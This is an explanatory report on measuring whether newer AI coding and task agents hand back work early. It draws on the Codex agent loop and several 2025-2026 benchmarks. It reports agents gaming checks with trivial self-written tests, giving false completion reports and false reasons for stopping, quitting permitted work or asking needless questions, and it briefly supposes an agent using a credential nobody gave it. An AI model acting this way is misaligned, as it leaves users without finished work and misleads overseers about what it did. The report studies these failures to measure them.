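# Do Newer AI Agents Quit Less Often? The Evidence on Early Handback, 2024 to 2026

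## What it means for an agent to hand back early

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. Given a bug to fix, it reads files, edits them, runs the tests, looks at the output and tries again. A handback occurs when the agent stops and returns control to the person who set the task. The handback is early if useful, permitted work remained and the agent needed no human input to do it. For example, a coding agent asked to update ten files hands back early if it stops after three, whether it asks to go on or reports that all ten are done.

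When an agent hands back early, the task stalls until the user notices, figures out where things stand and tells it to continue. Developers of AI models say that each new release hands back early less often. This claim is hard to check because agents can also run longer when people give them bigger tasks, when the software around the model keeps prompting it to continue, or when users have learned to leave it alone. Separating these causes starts with how an agent stops.

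### One task from request to stop

The language model only reads and writes text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the tool calls, manages the model's memory and decides when a run ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through a small example in which a user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project.

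The harness puts that sentence at the end of a longer prompt, after general instructions, a list of available tools (a command-line shell, a planning tool, web search), a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask before running a command, and the current working directory. The model first replies with some reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. Every later step works the same way, and Bolin remarks that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it stops.

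The agent stops when the model sends a message with no tool call in it, here a line reporting that it has added the diagram. Codex displays the line and puts the cursor back in the input box. Everything from the user's message to this point is one turn. In Bolin's example, the user then objects that the diagram is missing the bike shed, which starts a second turn that includes the full history of the first. Both turns belong to one run, which is the whole attempt at the task from start to final stop.

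The first stop was not early, because nobody had asked for a bike shed. The user wanted more after seeing the result, as users often do, so a follow-up message alone is weak evidence that an agent quit too soon.

A reply without a tool call ends the agent's turn, whatever the reply contains. It may be a true report, a false report, a question or an admission of failure. Bolin notes that the closing message often answers the request but may also be a follow-up question. A log of stops records all of these as the same kind of event, so telling them apart requires reading the transcript and checking the files.

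### The ways a run can end

| Ending | What happens | Early handback? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | The agent has done the work and reports it | No |
| False completion report | The agent reports unfinished work as finished | Yes |
| Needed question | The agent asks for something only a human can supply | No |
| Unneeded question | The agent asks about something it could have settled itself | Yes |
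| "Shall I continue?" | The agent reports progress and waits for a go-ahead | Yes, unless the user asked for a checkpoint |
| Giving up | The agent reports that it cannot do the task | Only if a workable, permitted route remained |
| User interruption | A human stops the agent | No |
| Budget or context limit | The money, time or memory allowance runs out | No |

The last two rows get a "no" because the agent did not choose to stop. These stops still affect how long runs last. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long session fills it. Codex handles this by compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter stand-in so that the agent can carry on. Bolin writes that users had to trigger compaction by hand in an early version, and that the harness now does it automatically past a set threshold. The same model could run longer under the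 newer version without being any less likely to quit.

An agent can falsely report that a task is complete without lying. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents in training that guessed which tests the evaluation would run, wrote a couple of easy ones themselves and declared the task done as soon as those passed. In an example Fu takes from Google DeepMind's work, an agent writes a test that an empty list should return an empty list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list, so the test passes but the real requirement isn't met. Fu, a practitioner who gives no figures, also has the impression that the problem tends to get worse as models grow larger and more capable, which is the opposite of what developers announce.

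The model card for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, as Fu quotes it, uses "agentic laziness" for stopping prematurely, giving incomplete answers or cutting corners. The term is broader than early handback because it also covers agents that cut corners without stopping.

Questions an agent needs to ask don't count as early handbacks. If they did, the best score would go to an agent that always guessed instead of asking. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) criticize current agents both for continuing past decisions that belonged to the user and for stopping to ask for unnecessary confirmations. Some questions also come from the harness. Codex's prompt, for example, includes rules on when to ask permission before running a command, and an agent that stops under such a rule is following a setting the user can loosen.

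### Two hard cases

Suppose an agent has to move a customer table into a new database and needs a password that only a human can properly supply. Asking for the password is right, and the handback is not early if the agent has already done the work that doesn't require it. But if the agent asks in the first minute, before writing the migration script, the handback is early, because it could have written the script and tested it on a local copy first. The condition about human input therefore has to apply to the work that remains, since one missing item doesn't justify stopping work that doesn't depend on it.

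If the password is instead in a colleague's settings file on the same machine, the agent could carry on, but only by using a credential that nobody gave it. The definition includes the word "permitted" to cover this case. Stopping is correct, and taking the password is a different and worse fault than quitting. It is related to over-persistence, which is carrying on after the evidence shows that only outside help can restore progress.

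The second case is an ambiguous request. A user asks for an export button on a sales page and doesn't name a file format. Every other page in the program exports CSV, a plain spreadsheet format. The agent stops and asks which format to use. This is a mild early handback because, although an answer would help, the agent could choose CSV, mention the choice in its closing message and let the user change it in a minute.

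That verdict depends on there being an obvious default and on a wrong guess being easy to undo. Otherwise, the agent may well need to ask. Guo and colleagues found that people often didn't mention preferences, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent heading for the wrong product. In that case, a sensible agent would pick a likely brand, fill the basket and ask before paying. For a non-refundable flight, it should probably ask sooner. Two careful people will sometimes label the same question differently, so any count of early handbacks depends partly on judgement.

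### A "handback rate" that runs the other way

Guo and colleagues also use "handback rate" for the opposite event. They recorded 400 web-browsing sessions in which 20 people each worked through 20 tasks alongside an agent, and logged every human takeover. Their handback rate is the share of those takeovers after which the agent gets control back and takes at least one more action.

When the rate measures how often users return control to the agent, a high figure is usually good news. The users whom the researchers call "Collaborative" step in briefly and fairly early, then let the agent resume. "Takeover" users step in late and tend to finish the job themselves, so their rate is low. Everywhere else in this subject, handback means the agent passing control to the user, and a high rate may mean that the agent keeps stopping, so the two figures can't go in one table.

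### The "laziness" complaints of 2023 and 2024

Complaints about models leaving work undone predate the coding agents now in common use. In late 2023 users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, began calling it lazy. They complained of bad or incomplete answers, especially in code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. On 8 December ChatGPTapp (2023), the product's account on X, acknowledged the feedback and wrote that OpenAI had not updated the model since 11 November and that the reported laziness "certainly isn't intentional". A popular theory was that the model had learned from its training text that people slack off in December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* cites a developer who got 5% shorter answers when the prompt said it was December instead of May, but describes the theory as unproven.

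On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released an updated preview of GPT-4 Turbo, the newer version of GPT-4. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) describes the update as "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task", but contains no figure for the reduction. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, reported that by early February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was telling users that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy".

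A test already existed outside OpenAI. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, from the open-source coding assistant aider, describes a benchmark of 89 tasks drawn from nine popular Python projects. In each task, the model has to move one method out of a class and make it a free-standing function, which is close to cut and paste. The checker then confirms that the file still parses and that the new function exists, and compares its size with that of the original method. A function whose body has been replaced by a comment reading "include original method body" fails the size check.

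The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% when it had to write its edits in aider's older format, and it left lazy comments in 12 of the 89 tasks. Aider then kept the model and changed only the harness, switching to unified diffs, the line-by-line format that programmers use to show changes. The score rose to 61% and lazy comments fell to 4 tasks. Prompts claiming that the user had no hands, or would tip $2,000, lowered the scores. A score of 20% means about 71 failures, at most 12 of them with a lazy comment. Most of the failures therefore had another cause, plausibly edits that failed to apply, so the benchmark's headline score is a rather loose measure of laziness.

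With that caveat, the January update did poorly. In aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, the new model scored below its predecessor with unified diffs and above it with the older format, so which model looked lazier depended on the edit format. Aider concluded that the update seemed lazier overall. The next version, in April 2024, scored 34%, and aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) ranks it the laziest GPT-4 Turbo "by a significant margin". Across these two releases, the one public test built to measure laziness gave at best mixed support to the developer's claim of less laziness.

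None of this measured early handback, however. Lazy coding happens inside a single reply, when the model writes a placeholder where the code should go, whereas early handback concerns when the agent's loop ends. An agent may write a placeholder at step 5 and fill it in at step 40, which is not a fault. It may also hand back early without any lazy coding, by writing correct code for two files out of ten and stopping. Both faults occur when the agent reports success with the placeholder still there, which is a false completion report.

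### Which model came after which

Judging whether newer models quit less often requires knowing the order in which they were released. Most of the evidence concerns two model families, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. Google's Gemini is the third large family.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Claude, Claude 2 | GPT-4 (March), GPT-4 Turbo (November) |
| 2024 | Claude 3 (March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June, updated October) | GPT-4o (May), o1-preview (September) |
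| January to June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (May) | GPT-4.1 and o3 (April) |
| July to December 2025 | Opus 4.1 (August), Sonnet 4.5 (September), Haiku 4.5 (October), Opus 4.5 (November) | GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) |
| January to June 2026 | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (February), Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 (April), Opus 4.8 (May), Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 (June) | GPT-5.3-Codex (February), GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.5 (April), GPT-5.6 preview (June) |
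| July to October 2026 | Opus 5 (July), Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 (September), Haiku 5.5 (October) | GPT-5.6 general release (July), GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6.1 Terra (October) |

Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. The release months for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and the three 5.5 models are inferences from the earliest retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. For active models with a known release date, the earliest retirement date is exactly one year after release.

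The useful comparison is between successive releases of the same size in the same family, such as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic's sizes, from smallest to largest, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and, since June 2026, Fable. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, for selected customers. OpenAI adopted a similar scheme with GPT-5.6, and *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Sol as the flagship, Terra as the everyday model and Luna as the cheap, fast one. Companies use "generation" loosely. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), while Anthropic went from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 in about six months. Haiku 5.5 is newer than Fable 5.1 but three sizes smaller, so it could hand back sooner without that being evidence that progress has reversed.

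## How handback and run length are measured

Researchers and developers publish several similar-sounding measures that could be used to compare Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7. These measures divide different counts by different totals, so one can rise while another falls for the same model. The table shows each measure as a fraction and lists the main things besides the agent's readiness to stop that affect it.

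| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handback rate per run | Runs whose final stop is the agent's own | All runs | Size of the budget |
| Handback rate per turn | Turns that the agent ends itself | All turns | How often users interrupt, how finely they divide the work |
| Early handback rate | Runs or turns that end in an early handback | All runs or all turns | Task length, who does the judging |
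| Early-stop rate | Runs in which the agent declares the task finished before a fixed number of steps | All runs | Efficiency of the agent, size of the task |
| Non-finish rate | Runs in which the agent never declares the task finished | All runs | Time limits, design of the harness |
| Low-progress stops | Failed runs that the agent ended with little done and much budget left | Failed runs that the agent ended | How many runs fail, how generous the budget is |
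| Turn duration | Elapsed time from the start of work to the next stop | None (a median or other percentile over all turns) | Speed of the model, size of the task, mix of users |
| Human interventions per session | Users' messages, corrections and interruptions during the work | All sessions | Session length, approval settings, trust |

### Handbacks per run and per turn

The plain handback rate includes successes, because an agent also returns control when it finishes the job, so the rate per turn is always high. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent Claude Code, users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns and more experienced users around 9%. If the agent ended nearly all the other turns itself, its handback rate was about 95% with the newer users and 91% with the more experienced ones. That difference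 doesn't show whether the agent quits early.

Counting only early handbacks helps, but the rate still depends on whether it is calculated per run or per turn. Suppose an agent has to update ten files and pauses after each of the first nine to ask whether it should go on. The run has ten turns and nine early handbacks, so the rate is 90% per turn, and 100% per run if one early handback is enough to count the run. If the next model pauses only twice, its rate falls to 67% per turn (two of three) but stays at 100% per run. The drop from nine interruptions to two shows up best in the number of early handbacks per run. However, a user who has learned to write "do all ten without checking in" may get no early handbacks from either model.

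### Early-stop and non-finish rates

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) has 104 tasks, in each of which an agent starts with a requirements document and an empty folder and must write a complete Python library without human help. The early-stop rate is the share of tasks in which the agent called the harness's "finish" tool within 100 steps. The non-finish rate is the share in which it never called that tool.

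GPT-5 looks fairly persistent by its early-stop rate, which was 13.4% against 49.0% for a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3, but its non-finish rate was 84.5%. The non-finish rate combines two nearly opposite behaviors: stopping to ask "should I proceed?" and still working when the system timed out. Ding and colleagues attribute GPT-5's non-finish rate mainly to waiting for the user, which is consistent with its short runs, averaging only 78 steps.

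The non-finish rate also applies only to harnesses with a finish tool. In a harness like Codex, any reply without a tool call ends the turn, so the rate has no direct equivalent.

### Failed runs with budget to spare

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, ran five models on simulated business tasks of increasing size and counted failed final answers where the agent had completed under 25% of the task's goals with over 50% of its tool calls left. At the largest size, 381 runs met both conditions, which is 54.0% of the 706 failed answers for which both measurements existed, or 36.3% of all 1,050 runs. Changing the cut-off for remaining tool calls has a smaller effect than changing the denominator. The 54.0% figure rises to 58.9% with a 40% cut-off and falls to 47.5% with a 60% cut-off.

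Measuring early quitting as a share of failed runs can be misleading when models improve. If an older model fails 60 of 100 runs and quits early in 15 of those, its share is 25%. If a newer model fails only 20 of 100 and quits early in 10 of those, its share is 50%. The share has doubled even though the number of early stops has fallen by a third.

"Budget left" also depends on which budget is measured. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave agents chains of 5 to 15 programming requests, each with a limit of two to four hours. For six of their nine models, the median failed request used only 24–37% of its time. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), where agents work in simulated laboratories, failing runs had spent a median of 91% of their budget on the tasks where experiments count against the budget. The tasks differ, so the two results don't conflict, but an agent can run out of experiments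 with hours left. The two agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had separate allowances of tokens, outside computing and time. Both ended with less than half their token money spent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. That agent had both money and time left, which is more convincing evidence of an early stop than either alone.

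### From a chance of stopping to the length of a run

Most of these measures depend on how long the task is, and a little arithmetic shows how strongly. In the loop described earlier, every reply from the model is a chance to stop. Suppose a task needs *n* replies and the agent stops too soon at each of them with the same small chance *h*. It gets past the first with probability 1 − *h*. It gets past the first two with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *h*), and past all *n* with probability

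(1 − *h*)^*n*

| Chance of stopping at each point | Reaches the end of 10 points | Of 100 points | Of 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The two agents are hard to tell apart at any single point, because one carries on 990 times in 1,000 and the other 999. Over 100 points, though, the first finishes 37% of its tasks and the second 90%.

How much a lower handback rate lengthens runs depends on the length of the task. If *h* is the chance that the agent hands back at each step, runs on a task with no natural end average 1/*h* steps, so cutting *h* from 1% to 0.1% raises the average from 100 steps to 1,000. If the task ends at step 100, the same cut raises the average only from about 63 steps to about 95. A developer who tests on open-ended projects can therefore truthfully report runs ten times as long, while users with 100-step tasks see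 runs about 50% longer from the same change in the model.

The table's columns compare two agents, and its rows show how task length affects each one. An agent with *h* fixed at 1% stops early on 10% of the 10-point tasks and 63% of the 100-point tasks. If people give each new model longer tasks, early stops can therefore become more frequent even if newer models are less likely to stop at any given point. To compare results from tasks of different lengths, one can solve the formula for *h*. If a share *s* of runs reaches the end, then *h* = 1 − *s*^(1/*n*). A model that finishes 80% of 50-point tasks and a model that finishes 41% of 200-point tasks have the same *h*, a bit under 0.5%.

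A constant *h* is a simplification. Zeng and colleagues found that agents typically stop once the tests they can see, or tests they wrote themselves, have passed, so the risk of stopping is concentrated at a few moments. The risk may also grow with the size of the task. At the smallest size, Liu and colleagues found 5 low-progress stops in 1,050 runs. The largest tasks involve roughly 16 times as much tool traffic, so a constant *h* would predict low-progress stops in about 7% of those runs, but they found 36%. This check is crude, since each size covers a range of lengths and only one type of stop is counted. Still, it suggests that the agents were more likely to stop, per unit of work, on larger tasks.

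If someone prompts an agent to continue every time it stops, the run lasts until the budget runs out, whatever *h* is. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the public results of PostTrainBench, another benchmark, include a note that someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. A harness that sends such prompts automatically has the same effect, and the long run is then attributed to the model.

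### Minutes, steps and interventions

Anthropic measures turn duration as the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops, whether it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Its headline figure, a rise to over 45 minutes, is for the 99.9th percentile, so only about one turn in a thousand lasts that long. A change in who uses the product can move such an extreme percentile even if the model stays the same.

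Generation speed also affects how long a turn takes. Anthropic says its fast mode for Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times faster than the regular version. If a 45-minute turn included 15 minutes of waiting for tools, which fast mode doesn't speed up, it would take 15 + 30 / 2.5 = 27 minutes in fast mode. Measured by elapsed time, the agent would seem 40% less autonomous, even though it made the same edits and stopped in the same place. Subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts to work in parallel, also shorten turns, while slow tools and slow models lengthen them. The time horizons published by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, are based on how long a task would take a skilled person, not on how long the agent ran.

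Counting steps instead of minutes removes the effect of model speed, but more steps don't always mean more work done. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step of a run and later tested each version against the benchmark's tests, which the agent never saw. In their main settings, a median of 35–60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct version. The agents mostly spent these steps checking and looking around. Some checking is sensible, since the agent can't know that it has already passed. But a newer model that was better at recognizing a finished job would have shorter runs, which would look like a decline on a chart of run length.

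Human interventions per session are also a flawed measure. Claude Code by default makes users approve each action, so the count depends on whether approvals count as interventions. In Anthropic's data, experienced users use automatic approval more often but also interrupt more often, so an average can combine two opposite trends. Longer sessions also have more interventions. A user who believes an agent's false claim that it finished doesn't intervene, so the session looks like a success.

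### Deciding whether a stop was early

Every early-handback figure depends on a person or an automated method to assess the agent's stops. The most common method is a set of hidden tests, run after the agent stops. These tests take few resources to run and don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they show only whether the work was complete, not whether the agent could have continued or needed something from a human.

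Tests also fail work that is fine. Zeng and colleagues report that when OpenAI had people review a sample of SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software bugs, the reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Zeng and colleagues' own benchmark has a strict pass mark for optimization tasks, where the agent must make a library faster without changing its output. Of the optimization requests that missed full credit, 88.2% had correct output but weren't faster than the reference solution, so it would be harsh to count them all as early stops.

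In other cases the tests are right and the agent hasn't detected its error. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a web-page layout engine that passed every public test but sized certain elements wrongly. The public tests had 2 cases for that type of element, and the hidden tests had 22. By the definition this was an early handback, because useful work remained. But the agent needed a better check on its work, and a little more persistence along the same lines wouldn't have helped.

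A fixed step threshold, like the 100 steps in *NL2Repo-Bench*, is simpler still. It counts an agent that properly builds a small library in 90 steps as stopping early, and it misses an agent that abandons a big library at step 101. The first error is plausible, since a quarter of the 104 libraries had 1,500 lines of code or fewer. The threshold can also penalize more capable models, since they may need fewer steps.

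Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, replaced the fixed threshold with one that depends on the run. They took repair tasks that an agent could solve and planted a fault in most of them, such as a source folder that the agent may not write to. For each fault they wrote a "blocker card", hidden from the agent, listing what the agent must have seen and tried before stopping is reasonable. In the folder example, a refused edit is only first contact. The evidence is sufficient once the agent has also checked who owns the files, or has tried to change the permissions and been refused. A program finds the step at which the evidence becomes sufficient. An agent that hands back before that step has stopped prematurely, and one that keeps trying long after it is over-persisting.

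This is the most exact of the methods because the researchers planted the fault and knew the right answer in advance, which is not the case for real stops. Their experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about judging a model's character from how its runs end. Among runs with a lasting fault, the share that hit the step limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7% when the researchers gave the same models a single tool for escalating to a human, with instructions for its use.

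For ordinary transcripts, researchers often use a language model as the judge. Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read the last messages from 2,157 requests, without telling it which model had written them or whether the work had passed. It labeled each as a clean report of completion, a report naming some problem, a stop blamed on the time limit, or no report. The two labels matched for 94.5% of the 209 requests it labeled twice. The judge was consistent, but it can be consistently wrong, so agreement with human readers would be stronger evidence.

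Such labels also record the reason the agent gave, which may be false. In *RoboARC* (2026), a benchmark of physical puzzles for robots, several models gave up on most of their failed runs and usually wrote that time was running out, although they had used up the budget in only 1–14% of those runs. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code stops, 35% of the stops offered the user a choice between approaches, 12% were requests for missing credentials or access, and 11% were requests for approval. These categories don't show whether a stop was warranted. A request for a password probably is, but a choice between two approaches may or may not be.

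Human reviewers can apply the whole definition, including whether the remaining work was permitted and whether the agent really needed the user's answer. Their review is slow because they have to follow hundreds of steps and work out what the agent could have done next. Careful reviewers will disagree about cases like the export button. A reviewer who knows that the tests failed will also find it easy to say that the agent should have kept going, so it's better to hide the result until the reviewer has made a judgment.

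### Done, and reported as done

A single success score combines whether an agent completed the task with whether it said so. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, scored the two separately for agents that act in simulated houses. If the task is to switch on a lamp and report it, one score records whether the lamp is on at the end, and the other also requires a correct report. Two models got the house into the right state about equally often, 40.4% and 39.9% of the time, but with the report included they scored 37.1% and 17.4%. The second model often reached the goal without ending the episode properly, for instance by continuing until it ran out of steps.

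The opposite mismatch is the false completion report, in which an agent reports completion and names no shortcoming although the work failed. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents did this in 52% of failed requests, and they gave the same kind of clean report in 73% of passed ones. Since 65% of all requests failed, false completion reports made up about 34% of all requests (0.65 × 0.52) and 57% of all clean reports. These percentages are easy to confuse because they count the same false reports against different denominators. The 57% is the most useful figure for a user who has just read "all done", because it shows how often such a report was false. For a developer comparing two models on the same tasks, the 34% is the better starting point, because its denominator, all requests, is the same for both. That figure also falls when a model simply fails less often, so it should be reported with the failure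 rate.

### A study that would settle the question

A convincing test would run successive models of the same size and family, say Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, on the same tasks in the same frozen harness, with automatic "continue" prompts switched off. It would set the budget in steps or tokens instead of minutes, so that faster models get no advantage, and make it large enough that agents rarely run out. The tasks would vary in length, so that *h* can be estimated separately for short and long work. Some would contain planted blockers like those Chen, Zhao and colleagues used, to check that the agent still stops when it should.

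Each model would need to run each task many times. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) repeated identical agent set-ups up to five times, and a substantial share of them produced a result on some repeats and ran out of budget on others. If one model reaches the end of 90% of its tasks and its successor 95%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 430 runs of each model.

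Hidden tests would then establish whether the work was complete. Reviewers who don't know the model or the test result would label stops as warranted or early, and a language model would label the rest once it had matched the reviewers on a sample. As a more direct check, the harness could send the single word "continue" to a copy of the run after each stop to see whether the agent makes further progress. If it does so without new information, useful work remained and the agent didn't need human input. The check is imperfect because "continue" hints that the job isn't finished, and an agent that makes no progress after the hint may still have missed something.

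Two studies have parts of this design. Zeng and colleagues used common tasks, hidden tests and labeled stops, but ran the models in four different harnesses. Chen, Zhao and colleagues used the same tools and faults for every model, but their eight models don't include successive releases of the same size. Deciding the matter would take raw counts of runs, steps, warranted stops and early stops for each model. The developers would be right if early stops per thousand steps fell from release to release at every task length while the agents still stopped at the planted blockers.

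## Benchmarks that count early stops

Benchmarks come closest to that design, because researchers give every model the same tasks and can check the work afterwards. Four benchmarks that appeared between December 2025 and late 2026 examine how each run ended as well as its score. They cover software, office work, patient care and scientific research, and in all of these areas agents often stopped while useful work remained. It is harder to tell from them whether newer models stop early less often, mainly because of which models the researchers tested.

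### Building a library from a document

*NL2Repo-Bench* (December 2025) has the most straightforward task of the four, writing a Python library from a requirements document. The 104 documents describe existing open-source libraries and average about 18,800 tokens (roughly 14,000 words). The agent has no step limit. When it stops, the researchers run the original library's tests, which the agent has never seen, and the score is the share that pass.

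They quote both stopping rates for three models, which they ran in the same open-source harness, OpenHands.

| Model | Called "finish" before step 100 | Never called "finish" | Called "finish" later | Mean steps per run | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 98.1% | 181 | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 2.1% | 78 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 4.8% | 70 | 13.8% |

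The "later" column is simply what remains after the two published rates. Sonnet 4 almost always got there and the other two almost never did. Nearly all of GPT-5's stops to ask whether it should proceed count as early handbacks, since the document held everything the agent needed and the answer could only have been yes. (GPT-5's two rates don't come out as whole numbers of runs from 104. They fit 13 and 82 runs out of 97, so seven runs may have dropped out somewhere, but that wouldn't change the picture.)

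In about half its runs, Qwen3-Thinking declared the library finished within 100 steps. The researchers suspect that the model concludes by reasoning alone that the code works and doesn't run it. This is a guess, but it is plausible because the version of Qwen3 without long reasoning averaged 213 steps and scored 17.9%. Qwen3-Thinking also never used the harness's planning tool. But planning doesn't seem to prevent early stops, since GPT-5 spent a larger share of its tool calls on planning than any other model and still stopped early.

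Unlike the non-finish rate, the step counts help a little in separating agents that waited for the user from those that ran out of time. GPT-5's longest run took 165 steps, fewer than Sonnet 4's average, so it is unlikely that many GPT-5 runs ended because the job was too long for the time allowed. This argument is weaker for Qwen3-Thinking, because a model that thinks at length before each step can run out of time in few steps, and the researchers don't say how much of its 46.2% is due to each cause.

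The 100-step threshold is also lower than it sounds. All nine models that ran in OpenHands averaged between 2.1 and 2.3 steps per tool call, which suggests that the researchers count a tool call and its output as separate steps. If so, a stop counts as "early" only if it comes before about the 45th tool call, and Sonnet 4 took about 85 tool calls to do the job.

Sonnet 4 has the lowest early-stop rate in the table, at zero, but it handed back unfinished work nearly every time. The agent declared the library finished in 102 of its 104 runs, and only five libraries passed all their tests. At least 97 of those declarations were therefore wrong, and the mean score of 37.0% suggests that many of the libraries were far from finished.

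Persistence alone wouldn't have fixed this. When the researchers showed the tests to Sonnet 4.5, running in Claude Code, its score rose from 40.2% to 59.4% and the number of fully passing libraries rose from 3 to 18, so the model could do some of the missing work once it could see what was missing. Stopping very early does lower the score, however. When the researchers capped the length of Sonnet 4.5's runs, its score rose steadily as the cap increased from 50 to 200 steps, then levelled off. A model that pauses at step 78 to ask for permission misses part of that gain.

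### Two pairs of successive versions

*NL2Repo-Bench* tests two pairs of successive versions from the same model family, using the same harness and tasks. The paper's discussion gives exact stopping rates for only one of these models, Sonnet 4, so the comparison has to use steps and scores.

| Model | Steps per run | Tool calls per run | Mean score | Score on libraries of 4,000+ lines | Libraries passing every test |
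|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 180.7 | 85 | 37.0% | 16.1% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 181.6 | 86 | 39.9% | 21.4% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 202.3 | 95 | 22.2% | 12.1% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 254.3 | 121 | 27.6% | 12.9% | 1 |

Sonnet 4.5 worked for the same number of steps as Sonnet 4 and did better on the largest libraries, but this isn't evidence that it quits less. Sonnet 4 already had no early stops and only two runs without a "finish" call, so Sonnet 4.5 had almost no room to improve on quitting. A benchmark can test the developers' claim only if the older model quits often enough for a drop to be measurable.

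The DeepSeek pair looks more like what developers describe. The newer version took 26% more steps, and its run lengths were also less scattered (a standard deviation of 120 steps, down from 171), which is what one would expect if fewer runs ended very soon. But steps can't show whether V3.2 stopped less readily or just needed more steps for the same job. Nearly all of its gain came on the small and medium libraries. On the largest ones, where stopping too soon ought to hurt most, the score barely moved. (One of the paper's tables gives V3.2 a mean score of 22.2%, which is V3.1's figure and looks like a copying slip, since the main results and the discussion both have 27.6%.)

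All the models in the paper date from 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released several generations since.

### Bigger tasks, more abandoned work

Liu and colleagues built *SkillHorizon* (October 2026) to make tasks longer while keeping the kind of work the same. One of its seven simulated businesses publishes documents. For each page, the agent must fetch the current versions of the pages that page depends on, run a supplied script, submit the result for review, publish it and update a tracker. The smallest tasks have 6 to 10 pages and the largest 52 to 105.

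A rule-based program solves each task before any model sees it. This proves that the task is possible and measures its size by the number of tokens that pass through the tools. That number is up to 64K in the smallest group of tasks and between 512K and 1M in the largest. The agent may make as many tool calls as the program did, plus extra calls equal to half the program's business operations, which leaves room for a fair number of mistakes.

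Five models each attempted all 1,050 tasks, 210 at each of five sizes. The 1,050 in the table is the number of runs at each size (five models times 210 tasks), not the number of tasks. A low-progress stop is again one with under 25% of goals met and over half the allowance unused.

| Task size (tokens) | Low-progress stops | Failed final answers with both measurements | Share of those answers | Share of all 1,050 runs |
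|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 5 | 206 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 128K | 21 | 406 | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 256K | 79 | 518 | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| 512K | 191 | 609 | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| 1M | 381 | 706 | 54.0% | 36.3% |

Both percentages are correct, but they have different denominators. The 54.0% is the share of failed answers that came from agents that had barely started, while the 36.3% is the share of all runs that ended this way. Someone about to hand over a task of this size doesn't yet know whether it will fail, so the 36.3% is more relevant. It also grows faster from the smallest task size to the largest, by a factor of 76 compared with about 22 for the other, because failed answers became more than three times as common. A few failed answers lack one of the measurements, including 36 at the largest size. If all 36 were low-progress stops, the share of all runs would be 39.7%.

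These stops were intentional, because an agent had to confirm that it wanted to end the entire task. After it submitted a final answer, it received a confirmation prompt and had to submit again without doing any more work. The instructions had already explained that a final answer is not a progress update. In one of the largest document tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a final answer after publishing 11 of 81 pages and using 10% of its permitted tool calls (172 of 1,715), then submitted again when prompted. The harness had not yet needed to compact the session, so lost memory can't explain the stop.

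On the largest tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash made low-progress stops in 156 of its 210 runs (74%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 88 of 210. The other three models (Grok 4.6, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) made 137 between them, in about 22% of their runs. Gemini made none on the smallest tasks, which used the same harness and differed only in size.

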